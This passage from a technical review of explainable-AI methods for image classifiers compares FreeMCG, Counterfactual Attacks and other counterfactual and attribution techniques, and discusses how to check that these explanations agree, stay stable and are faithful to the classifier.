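Here $\bar x$ and $\bar f$ are averages over the neighbours, $p$ is the list of probabilities the classifier gives the original image, and $e_c$ is a list with 1 for class $c$ and 0 for every other class. The square bracket is a single number, which is positive if the neighbour favours class $c$ more than the average neighbour does. In an example from Kim and colleagues, four classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If $c$ is the first class, the weights $e_c-p$ are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1.

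The idea comes from the ensemble Kalman filter, which uses the covariance across a set of trial points when nobody can compute a gradient. If the neighbours are close together, then

$$v_c \approx C\,\nabla_x\log p_c(x), \qquad C=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-\bar x)(x_k-\bar x)^{\top}$$

$C$ describes how the pixels vary together among the neighbours. Multiplying the gradient by $C$ stretches it in directions where the neighbours vary a lot and removes its components in directions where they don't vary at all.

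Suppose an image has two pixels, and realistic images always have two equally bright ones. Let the score be $f=5x_1-4x_2$. The gradient is $(5,-4)$, so a gradient step brightens one pixel and darkens the other, and the result is no longer realistic. Now take three neighbours of the image $(0.5,\,0.5)$:

| Neighbour | Score | Difference from mean image | Difference from mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
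| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 |

Multiplying the last two columns and averaging gives about $(0.007,\,0.007)$, a direction that brightens both pixels equally. Three queries were enough to find the realistic direction that raises the score.

This works because $v_c$ is a combination of differences between neighbours. If the neighbours lie on the data manifold and the manifold is nearly flat around the image, a small step along $v_c$ stays close to the manifold. The link to the gradient also requires that the neighbours lie within a small distance $\delta$ of their average and that the classifier's gradient changes smoothly. Kim and colleagues prove that the error is then of order $\delta^3$. Since $C$ shrinks like $\delta^2$, the relative error is of order $\delta$, so halving the spread of the neighbours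 roughly halves it.

In practice, FreeMCG meets both assumptions only loosely. For attribution maps, Kim and colleagues use noise levels from 10% to 70% of the way through the diffusion model's schedule, and they found this mix crucial for capturing both coarse and fine features. But with heavy noise, the one-step estimate averages so many possible clean images that it tends to be blurred and far from the original. Kim and colleagues describe the estimate as good only up to moderate noise. The coarse part of the map therefore depends on neighbours that fit the theory badly.

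The method is well suited to classifiers behind an online service, provided the service returns logits or probabilities and not only the winning label. The formula uses logits, but the logarithms of the probabilities, which are all that many services make available, work just as well. They differ from the logits by the same constant for every class, and the constant cancels because the weights $e_c-p$ sum to zero.

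### One direction for two purposes

For an attribution map, $c$ is the class the classifier predicted. Kim and colleagues make 100 neighbours at each of seven noise levels, which takes 700 classifier queries. They average $v_c$ over the colour channels and display its absolute value, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would help or hurt the prediction.

For a counterfactual, $c$ is the target class. If the target is the second class in the four-class example, the weights are −0.7, 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1, so the search pushes the old class down and the new one up. Each step is

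$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha\,v_c(x_i) + \beta\,(x-x_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\beta$ sets how strongly the original image $x$ pulls the search back. Kim and colleagues ran 18 such steps on chest X-rays, with 100 new neighbours each time, or 1,800 queries. On photographs, this simple version was sensitive to its settings. There they add noise to 100 copies of the photograph, up to 40% of the schedule, and steer all of them with $v_c$ as the diffusion model removes the noise again. The counterfactual is the average of the finished copies. With up to 100 denoising steps, this can take 10,000 queries.

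In the shared formula, choosing another class changes only the weights $e_c-p$, so the same 700 queries are enough to compute a map for every class. A user who wants to know why the classifier did not predict "tiger" can see the map for "tiger" without further queries.

It also means that some agreement between the two explanations is automatic. If there are only two classes, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the weights are $(0.3,-0.3)$ for the predicted class and $(-0.7,\,0.7)$ for the other. These point in opposite directions, so with the same neighbours, the map and the first step of the simple search highlight the same pixels in the same proportions. This is true of any two-class classifier, however badly the neighbours represent it. So if the counterfactual changes the pixels where the map is bright, that is no evidence that either explanation is correct.

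Counterfactuals and attribution maps also place different demands on the direction. If the classifier in the two-pixel example were $f=x_1$, which ignores the second pixel, the three neighbours would get the same scores as before, so $v_c$ would be unchanged and both pixels would get the same attribution. This is right for a counterfactual, because a realistic image needs both pixels to change, but it is a defect in an attribution map meant to show which pixels the classifier uses. Integrated Gradients (IG) would give the second pixel zero attribution. Using more neighbours wouldn't help, because the two classifiers differ only when the pixels are unequal, which never happens in realistic images.

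The opposite mismatch may explain why SmoothGrad and IG were not the best search directions in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, since neither was designed as an objective to optimise. A quantity that works well for either attribution or counterfactual search needs separate testing for the other.

### Counterfactuals on photographs and X-rays

Kim and colleagues tested counterfactuals on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with a ResNet-50 classifier. The target was the most closely related class. They compared FreeMCG with DVCE and LDCE, two diffusion methods that use the classifier's gradients. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, people also rated the images on a five-point scale.

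| Method | Flip rate | FID | L2 distance from original | Visible change towards target | Similarity to original | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 85.8% | 71.4 | 996 | 2.38 | 3.26 | 2.77 |
| LDCE | 61.7% | 63.0 | 1,351 | 2.59 | 2.87 | 2.59 |
| FreeMCG | 51.5% | 66.9 | 1,001 | 3.74 | 3.52 | 3.13 |

People preferred FreeMCG on all three ratings, but it had the lowest flip rate, and nearly half of its images are not counterfactuals for the intended class. Kim and colleagues reply that many flips by the other methods are close to adversarial examples, and that a visible change can be informative even if the label stays the same. The ratings support the first claim, but the second depends on how much the target class's probability changes. If an edit raises the probability of "tiger" from 0.01 to 0.45, it is an informative near miss and may even serve as a semifactual. If the probability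 hardly changes, the image shows what a tiger looks like but reveals little about the classifier. Printing the probabilities before and after the edit next to each image would let readers distinguish the two cases.

The comparison also favours FreeMCG in some ways. Kim and colleagues ran DVCE without the second, attack-resistant classifier that normally helps it avoid adversarial changes, reasoning that a user without access to the model would not have one. They also tried two values of $\beta$ for FreeMCG and selected the most informative example, which could have raised the human ratings. LDCE, however, had the advantage of text prompts such as "a photo of a tiger", while FreeMCG's diffusion model receives no text or class label. Kim and colleagues exclude prompts because they would let what the generator has learned about tigers into the explanation.

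The supplement to *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* reports results for different settings on 100 photographs. The flip rate fell from 65% with no pull towards the original to 28% with the strongest pull ($\beta=0.03$), though the images became much more realistic. The number of neighbours mattered less. Using 10 per step flipped 42% of the labels, while using either 100 or 200 flipped 46%, so someone who pays for each query could use 10 instead of 100 and lose little.

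Some of these labels might flip to the target class by chance, because adding noise to a photograph and removing it changes some details even without steering, and the target is the most similar class. Running the procedure with $\alpha=0$ as a further control would show how many labels flip without steering.

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise five conditions and normal scans on chest X-rays, then altered diseased scans so that it would classify them as normal. FreeMCG succeeded on 99.2% of the scans and DVCE on 97.9%, but FreeMCG moved the images 2.6 times as far from the originals and had a worse FID (42.5 against 23.6). Kim and colleagues take DVCE's small changes as a sign of adversarial examples. Small changes may also be a strength, since a counterfactual should stay close to the original. Without ratings by radiologists, the results don't show which interpretation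 is right.

Their most interesting X-ray example concerns cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. In the counterfactual, the heart shrinks and the ribs become more distinct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to associate visible ribs with a normal heart, a spurious correlation in its training data. This doesn't follow, for the reason shown in the two-pixel example. If scans with smaller hearts also tend to have clearer ribs, heart size and rib clarity will vary together among the neighbours, and FreeMCG will sharpen the ribs even if the classifier ignores them. One could test this by pasting only the sharper ribs into the original scan and querying the classifier again.

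### The attribution maps

Kim and colleagues tested the maps with ROAD (Remove and Debias), an ablation test that replaces removed pixels with slightly noisy values interpolated from the surrounding pixels, so that the shape of the removed area gives the classifier less information. On ImageNet, removing the pixels that FreeMCG ranked highest lowered the classifier's accuracy faster than removing those chosen by the plain gradient, IG, or the gradient multiplied by the input. On X-rays, accuracy was too noisy to be useful, so they measured the probability of the original prediction instead, which again fell fastest with FreeMCG.

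In the supplement, SHAP, HSIC and RISE, which also need only the classifier's outputs, all outperformed FreeMCG on ROAD. All three remove parts of the image and observe how the output changes. Kim and colleagues point out that this approach naturally suits a removal test but gives no direction for building a counterfactual.

RISE does almost the same calculation as FreeMCG, but with random masks in place of a diffusion model. It covers random parts of the image, runs the classifier on each result, and averages the masks, weighted by the classifier's score. Kavak and Wachinger argue that researchers should compare generative attribution methods with simple random controls before crediting the generator with any gain. They did not test FreeMCG, but the ROAD result for RISE suggests that FreeMCG doesn't need its diffusion model to rank pixels well. It may still need the diffusion model for the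 counterfactual.

The supplement also measures how much each map changes when the image changes slightly. The average was 0.40 for FreeMCG, 0.68 for RISE, 1.09 for the plain gradient and 1.32 for IG, where lower is better. Much of FreeMCG's stability probably comes from averaging over 700 neighbours, as SmoothGrad's does from averaging over noisy copies. Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a map that always highlighted the centre of the image, regardless of the classifier, would score zero.

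### Attributing the change to named attributes

Goldwasser and Hooker use the latent-space search described earlier, in which gradient steps change the photograph's code $z_0$ until the generated image reaches a chosen score for the target class. The name Counterfactual Attacks refers to the search's similarity to an adversarial attack.

To describe the result in words, they need a second set of images that people have labelled with attributes. CelebA, for example, has 40 labels for each face, such as smiling or wearing glasses. From these labels one can train a predictor $h_j$ that estimates how strongly attribute $j$ is present. If the search ends at $z_T$, the attribute's score is

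$$s_j = h_j(z_T)-h_j(z_0)$$

The predictors can take the latent codes as input, which the search has already computed, so computing the scores takes almost no extra time. The same subtraction works for counterfactuals from any other method if the predictors take images as input.

Suppose a classifier gives a face a score of 0.28 for "over 50", and the search raises it to 0.72. The numbers are invented.

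| | Grey hair | Glasses | Smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactual | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Attribute score | +0.55 | +0.35 | −0.05 |

Suppose the classifier's score is $0.2+0.8h$, where $h$ is the value for grey hair. This gives exactly 0.28 and 0.72, and glasses play no part. A user who saw the attribute scores would still probably conclude that the classifier relies mostly on grey hair and partly on glasses. The glasses appeared because older people in the generator's training photographs wear them more often, so changing the latent code to add grey hair also adds glasses. The attribute scores correctly describe how the two images differ, but they do not show which difference changed the classifier's score. Finding that out would require adding only the glasses, for instance by restricting the edit to the area around the eyes, which would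 leave the score at 0.28.

FreeMCG has the same weakness, and its mathematics is nearly the same. A small gradient step in the latent code moves the image in the direction $JJ^{\top}\nabla_x f_y$, where $f_y$ is the target score and $J$, as before, describes how each pixel responds to the code. If FreeMCG made its neighbours by adding small random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to that code, their covariance would be about $\sigma^2JJ^{\top}$, and FreeMCG would find the same direction from the classifier's scores alone. Both methods change whatever tends to change together in realistic images.

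The scores also miss any change that isn't on the attribute list, such as wrinkles that the search adds but nobody has labelled. The predictors can make mistakes too, since one trained on the same kind of faces may partly detect age when it is supposed to detect glasses.

Goldwasser and Hooker demonstrated the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (faces). For the digits, the explanation is the series of images, like the one of the misread 6. For the faces, they also give attribute scores and combine them over many photographs into global scores, which indicate the attributes that typically change with the prediction. The global scores have the same problem with the glasses, and averaging signed scores can also hide a change. If the search raises the glasses value by 0.3 in half of the faces and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the average is zero. The demonstrations show that the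 method produces readable explanations, but they don't establish that its counterfactuals or attributions are better than those of other methods, because there is no broad benchmark comparing them.

### Access, labels and cost

| | FreeMCG | Counterfactual Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to the classifier** | Scores or probabilities for all classes | Gradients |
| **Generator** | Diffusion model for the same kind of image | Generator with a latent code, plus a way to find the photograph's code |
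| **Extra labels** | None | Attribute labels, for the attribute scores only |
| **Attribution is for** | Pixels | Named attributes |
| **Work for the attribution** | 700 queries | Two evaluations of each attribute predictor |
| **Work for the counterfactual** | 1,800 to 10,000 queries | One forward and one backward pass per step |

FreeMCG takes a lot of computation to find a direction, because every neighbour needs a pass through the diffusion model as well as the classifier, and the diffusion model is usually much larger. IG needs no generator. The main reason to use FreeMCG is that it works without access to the classifier's weights. It also treats every classifier alike, which makes it convenient for comparing them. Kim and colleagues used it to produce counterfactuals for six ImageNet classifiers. In their cheetah-to-tiger example, classifiers trained with a newer preprocessing method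 seemed to have decision boundaries closer to human perception.

Kim and colleagues compared FreeMCG's counterfactuals only with those of gradient-based methods, although some other methods don't use gradients. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2024) describes one that needs only images and the classifier's predictions for them. It trains new text codes for Stable Diffusion, some for the structure of the images and some for the predicted class, and uses them to make the counterfactual. This method doesn't produce an attribution map, but it would be a fairer comparison for FreeMCG's flip rate than DVCE is.

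*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) computes attribution scores by averaging the classifier's gradients over a counterfactual search. Its experiments cover only tabular data on credit, obesity and fetal health, not images.

When there are many images to explain, the search may not need to be repeated for each one. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses a single image, and no gradients from the classifier, to find directions in the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder that can flip the classifier's decision across a whole dataset. It also combines these directions with a latent-space version of IG to produce attribution maps. A hospital explaining one classifier's decisions on thousands of scans could run the search once, while FreeMCG would need at least 2,500 queries for every scan.

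## Checking that the parts of the explanation agree and stay stable

Vats and colleagues supported their claim of consistency only with pictures. Measuring consistency takes three checks: whether the attribution map and the counterfactual's changes agree, whether both stay stable when the image changes very slightly, and whether another random seed or generator gives a similar result. An explanation set can pass one check and fail another. For example, if a little noise moves both the bright area of the map and the counterfactual's edit off an ulcer and onto a fold in the tissue, the map and counterfactual still agree, but neither is stable.

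### Overlap between the map and the edit

Divide the image into regions, add up the absolute attributions in each, and divide by the total. This gives region $i$ a share $a_i$ of the attribution. The difference map gives its share $c_i$ of the change in the same way. A simple measure of overlap is

$$O=\sum_i \min(a_i,\,c_i)$$

which is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if no region has both attribution and change.

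| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Region 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution share** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Change share** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| **Smaller of the two** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The overlap of 0.6 between the map and the edit in this example is barely higher than chance, since shuffling the five change shares at random gives 0.58 on average.

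Shuffling is too easy a control for real images, because objects, attributions and edits all tend to be near the centre. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compares attribution maps with masks of the edited areas in 100 images. The best trivial control pointed to the edited area more often than any real attribution method, because the edits were concentrated near the centre. A fairer control for a counterfactual is the overlap between the image's attribution map and the edits made to other images.

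The two mismatched regions need different explanations. Region 1 has half of the attribution but only a tenth of the change. Perhaps a small change there has a large effect, or the generator can't alter that region. The counterfactual may also have reached the new class by changing a different part of the image, as when editing the shore changed the predicted class from "volcano" to "seashore".

Region 5 has no attribution but contains 40% of the change. The change there may be a side effect of the generator, or the map may have missed something, as a map computed with a black baseline misses a black lesion. The edit may also have added evidence for the new class where the original had none. One can copy the original pixels back into region 5 and run the classifier again. If it still predicts the new class, the change in region 5 wasn't needed for that prediction. If it returns to the old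 class, this counterfactual depends on region 5, which the map doesn't show.

### Agreement by construction

Many combined methods guarantee some of the overlap between attributed and changed pixels in advance. Integrated Gradients (IG) with a counterfactual baseline gives zero attribution to unchanged pixels, so even a meaningless adversarial edit confined to one region would overlap perfectly with the IG map computed from it. An attribution mask, as in the method of Luu and colleagues, prevents changes to pixels without attribution.

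Some methods compute one part directly from the other. *ACAT* (2023) describes a saliency map made by averaging the differences between a scan and its counterfactuals. Goldwasser and Hooker also compute their attribute scores from the counterfactual, so the scores can't contradict it.

Testing whether an attribution map and a counterfactual agree requires producing each without using the other. *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers* (2023) has a suitable pair for photographs of cracked concrete, a difference map from the counterfactual and a separate Grad-CAM map. It compares each map with annotated masks of the cracks, and the difference map matches the masks much better. A low overlap between the two maps would not, on its own, have shown which was wrong.

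Even two good explanations need not overlap completely, because an IG map with a black baseline and a counterfactual answer different questions.

### Stability when the image barely changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure stability with a local Lipschitz estimate. If $E(x)$ is the attribution map for image $x$, then

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

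The stability estimate is the largest ratio of the change in the attribution map to the change in the image, among all images within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. If moving the image by 0.1 moves the map by 0.5, the ratio is 5. No value is good in itself, so the estimate is used to compare methods. In one example, a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost identical copy 0.7307, but the two gradient maps were remarkably different.

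Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested 512 ImageNet photographs. When they randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for plain gradients, IG and a third method, DeepLIFT. Counting individual pixels is a strict test, and they note that random noise left the overall shape of the maps much the same. Deliberate changes to the image changed the maps more, in one case moving the map's bright area from a trailer truck to a cloud above it without changing the predicted label. IG was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

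Curvature explains how this can happen. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, a small change $\delta$ in the image changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. For example, the one-pixel score $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x)$ rises by only 0.031 between $x=0$ and $x=0.031$, but its slope falls from 2 to about 0. A gradient map would make the pixel look important at the first point and irrelevant at the second.

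Recent experiments show that the problem persists in current networks. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 almost arbitrarily reordered the pixel rankings produced by gradient-based methods. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports that a vision transformer scored only 0.14 for stability under horizontal flips. Training the network to use consistent evidence raised the score to 0.27 but slightly reduced accuracy.

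*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) changes the attribution method instead. Its method, ERIG, divides the change in score at each step of the path among the pixels, using weights that stay nearly equal unless some gradients stand out. Myana, Jha and Wu estimated stability on 100 ImageNet images, with 50 random perturbations of each. Lower values in the table are better. The relative measure compares the percentage change in the attribution map with the percentage change in the image.

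| Method | ResNet-101, local Lipschitz | ResNet-101, relative | ViT-Base, local Lipschitz | ViT-Base, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.0307 | 30.3 | 0.0122 | 20.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.0062 | 102.3 | 0.0012 | 12.5 |
| ERIG | 0.0000038 | 1.1 | 0.000009 | 4.9 |

On ResNet-101, ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as IG by the local Lipschitz measure but only 28 times by the relative one, so much of the larger figure reflects the scale of the attribution values. Dividing every value in a map by 1,000 makes the local Lipschitz estimate 1,000 times smaller, although the picture looks the same. The choice of measure also changes how the methods rank, since SmoothGrad is more stable than IG on ResNet-101 by only one of the two measures.

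The relative measure can also improve without the map becoming more stable. Adding the same positive constant to every pixel of a positive map makes the map larger without making its changes larger, and ERIG's nearly equal weights may have a similar effect. It would help to add a rank correlation between the maps before and after the perturbation, which ignores both scale and constants. However, ERIG's maps did about as well as those of the best competing method in tests that add or remove pixels in order of rank, so they are not simply flat.

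More smoothing generally makes attributions more stable. According to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most the classifier's steepest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves the bound. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a similar idea to guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the certified map. But stable explanations can still be wrong. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that a regression of the classifier's score on measured skin features ranked the features almost identically after retraining (correlation 0.976), yet the regression contradicted what happened when they changed the features in generated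 images.

### Stability of the counterfactual

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) defines instability as the expected distance between the counterfactual of an input and that of a slightly perturbed copy. This distance can be large even if the classifier is smooth. For example, fading the redness in an image might reach the decision boundary at a distance of 1.00, and smoothing the texture at 1.01. A little noise can reverse that order, so a search for the nearest counterfactual would change the texture instead of the redness. Both counterfactuals are valid, but a doctor who saw only one would not know that the other was almost as close.

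Developers can exploit such jumps. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes a way to train models that appear fair to auditors but, when the input is slightly perturbed, give certain groups counterfactuals that are much easier to reach. In experiments on loan and crime data, the perturbation made the change these groups needed up to 20 times smaller. The data were tabular, so the figure does not carry over to images.

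Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, test a related kind of stability for images. They train a copy of the classifier to imitate the original, starting from different random weights, and count how many of the counterfactuals that flip the original's label also flip the copy's. One task used photographs of faces with an added copyright tag that was correlated with smiling. The diffusion method DiME flipped 88.5% of the original classifier's labels, but only 12.4% of these flips also occurred in the copy. On the same faces without the tag, 91% of the flips also occurred in the copy.

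Their own method, SCE, flipped 94% of the labels in the first task, and all of the flips carried over. This comparison somewhat favours SCE because SCE searches for counterfactuals with the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes its changes more likely to work on copies in general.

### Several valid answers or generator noise

An image can have several valid counterfactuals because the original doesn't determine everything in the changed version. For example, a closed mouth hides the person's teeth, so a generator can add different smiles. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, describe this as a distribution over hidden factors, which leads to a distribution over counterfactuals. The classifier can also respond to several features. When Bender and colleagues explained a classifier for blond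 hair, one counterfactual changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with gender, which revealed a shortcut that the first alone would not have shown.

Bender and colleagues measure diversity by comparing the directions of two edits in a space of meaningful attributes:

$$\text{diversity}=1-\frac{\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2}{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_2\rVert}$$

Diversity is 1 if one edit changes only hair colour and the other only gender features, and 0 if both edits go in the same direction. Rerunning an older method with a new seed often yields little diversity, so SCE blocks the changes it has already used. On the smiling task without the tag, SCE's diversity was 0.73, compared with 0.19 for ACE. But two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so meaningless noise would also score close to 1, and diversity is informative only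 if the edits are real.

A null edit, in which the generator should reproduce the image unchanged, measures the generator's error. Monteiro and colleagues repeat the null edit several times to make the error easier to see. Suppose the null edit changes both the background and the mouth by an average of 0.05 per pixel, while the counterfactual changes the background by 0.06 and the mouth by 0.40. Only the change to the mouth is clearly larger than the generator's error.

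Monteiro and colleagues also recommend a reversal test, in which the generator makes a change and then undoes it, and the result should match the original. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image passes both this test and the null-edit test perfectly, so the tests are not enough on their own. The null edit also isn't well defined for every generator. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves it out for diffusion models that use guidance and reports reversibility instead.

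Rahman and colleagues show that a random seed can strongly affect an image's colour. Their diffusion model generated skin lesions with adjustable features, and the average colour of the starting noise predicted 90% of the variation in the average colour of the finished image. About 80% of the test images had colours outside the normal range until the researchers corrected the starting noise. Changing only the target colour moved the melanoma score by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, depending on the classifier, while raising the pigmentation setting from its lowest to its highest value increased the score by 2.77. Without a fixed colour, someone comparing two seeds could easily mistake a difference in colour for an effect of pigmentation.

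More seeds can't reveal a bias shared by all of one generator's images. Averaging IG over 50 counterfactuals made little difference in the medical tests by Geiger and colleagues, but all 50 came from the same generator. Kelly and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can reflect the generator's biases as well as the classifier, so the check should include a second generator of a different type. If both generators change the mouth and only one changes the background, the background change probably reflects that generator's bias rather than the classifier.

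Variation between seeds is easier to interpret if each edit targets a known feature. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) make each counterfactual by moving the image's code along one learned direction, such as "rail tracks" for a classifier of railway cars. They then check that the real classifier changes its prediction and that the intended feature changed. A user can therefore compare edits along the same direction across seeds.

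### Whether the score moves steadily along the path

If an explanation set comes from a path of images, the classifier's score should move steadily towards the new class. For scores $f_0,\dots,f_k$ along the path, one can compute

$$S=\frac{|f_k-f_0|}{\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}|f_{j+1}-f_j|}$$

which is 1 if the score never turns back. The invented path with scores of 0.97, 0.90, 0.46, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.18 has a net change of 0.79 and a total movement of 1.03, so $S$ is 0.77. The number of times the score crosses 0.5, here three, belongs beside this figure.

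Some methods select or train for steady paths, so a steady path from one of them is weaker evidence that the classifier is smooth. Lang discards a coordinate if its effect on the score is inconsistent in direction. *DISSECT* (2021) describes an earlier method, Progressive Exaggeration, that trains the generator to produce images with the requested scores. Sobieski and Biecek show scores changing smoothly along their global directions, but they plotted only images for which they had found a counterfactual. A fair test would also include the images for which they found none.

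The images need checking as well as the scores. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a baseline method's images became far less realistic when its settings forced every label to flip. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, add that even a realistic image can be adversarial, because a flexible generator can exploit a poor measure of distance. They measure distance with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. They first look for a smooth path to a real image of the target class, then move the endpoint closer to the original image. This should make the path easier to understand, but it could also hide a fragile pattern that the classifier uses.

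### Finding the source of a failure

The classifier, the generator and the attribution method can each cause an inconsistency. Replacing one while keeping the other two fixed helps find the source.

| Failure | Most likely source | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Slight noise changes one attribution map, but other maps and the counterfactual stay the same | Unsuitable attribution method | Use another method or more smoothing |
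| Slight noise changes every map and the counterfactual | Rough classifier | Repeat with a smoother copy of the classifier |
| The null edit alters the image, or the background changes with the seed | Poor generator | Repeat with another generator |
| The score rises and falls along the path | Rough classifier or poor generator | Make the same change with another generator |
| A region changes but has no attribution | Poor generator or unsuitable attribution method | Restore the region's original pixels |

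Ghorbani and colleagues argue that fragile maps come from the network, since the gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image. Whether to smooth the map then depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that a developer looking for bugs may want to see every influence, including unstable ones, while someone studying what the images show needs the evidence that the classifier uses consistently. A developer should therefore keep the unsmoothed map, and a doctor may be better served by a smoothed one labelled as such.

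## Checking that the explanation is faithful to the classifier

A set of explanations can be stable and free of contradictions but still misdescribe the classifier. Explanations are faithful when they agree with what the classifier computes. Their overlap with a doctor's outline of the disease doesn't measure this. Suppose the X-ray from the earlier example, with a hospital's label in the corner, also shows a collapsed lung. There are four possible cases.

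| | Map marks the lung | Map marks the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses the lung** | Faithful, matches the doctor | Unfaithful, doesn't match |
| **Classifier uses the label** | Unfaithful, matches the doctor | Faithful, doesn't match |

The overlap is high whenever the map marks the lung, whichever of the two the classifier uses. High overlap indicates faithfulness only if the doctor and the classifier rely on the same evidence, and whether they do is often what someone wants to find out. For this reason, *RISE* (2018) argues that regions drawn by people cannot show what caused a classifier's decision. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) still reports overlap, but only as a proxy for faithfulness.

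*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) tests maps on a synthetic dataset where the regions that differ between the classes are known. It divides the area shared by the map and the true region by the area that either covers. Its counterfactual GAN reached 91% and Grad-CAM 31%. Overlap on artificial images doesn't show whether a map is faithful to the classifier, because the classifier may need only one corner of an object to recognise the class, and a faithful map would then cover only that corner.

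Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the two standards gave different results on breast MRI. For malignant scans, most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, but hiding the highlighted areas lowered the classifier's confidence much faster for some maps than for others.

### Removing and restoring pixels

*RISE* defines two tests that involve only the classifier. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. With $n$ steps, the scores are

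$$\text{Deletion}=\frac1n\sum_{q} f(x\text{ without its top }q), \qquad \text{Insertion}=\frac1n\sum_{q} f(\text{only the top }q\text{ of }x)$$

where $q$ is a share of the pixels. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM beat a random order on both tests, using 200 images of hand signs. Its deletion score was 0.081 against 0.211 (lower is better), and its insertion score was 0.888 against 0.605 (higher is better). *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports the same tests on diseased leaves. Grad-CAM and a variant of it beat the random order on insertion but, puzzlingly, did worse on deletion, scoring 0.34 to 0.36 against 0.225.

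*AgroVisNet* explains that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so removing one compact area leaves plenty of evidence. Random removal makes holes across the whole leaf, which probably spoils its texture sooner. This explanation is plausible, but a researcher who relies on deletion for hand signs and insertion for leaves should choose the test for each dataset before seeing the scores.

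According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours sharp maps, while the insertion test favours spread-out maps, which bring in secondary evidence earlier. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps use images close to the original, whereas insertion starts with images far from it.

The softmax information curve, from *XRAI* (2019), is a form of insertion that counts information instead of pixels. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes the steps:

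1. Blur the image, then restore the sharp pixels in the map's top few per cent.
2. Estimate how much information the result contains from the size of the compressed image file.
3. Run the classifier and divide its probability for the original label by the probability it gave the full image.
4. Repeat for many thresholds and images, and plot the median ratio at each level of information.

Restoring a patch of plain sky adds many pixels but little information, so it lowers a map's score less under this measure than in ordinary insertion. Integrated Gradients (IG) scored significantly worse with a black baseline than with a random one. *XRAI* defends the measure by noting that the measure's rankings agree with general opinion and with visual inspection. This is weak support for a faithfulness test, because people tend to prefer maps that look plausible.

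### Images unlike any in the training data

The main problem with deletion, insertion and the information curve is that they test the classifier on images unlike any in its training data, such as a photograph with a blacked-out region or a blurred one with a few sharp patches. If the probability of "zebra" falls when a black square covers the head, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the square itself. Geiger and colleagues could not separate these possibilities in their own ablation test.

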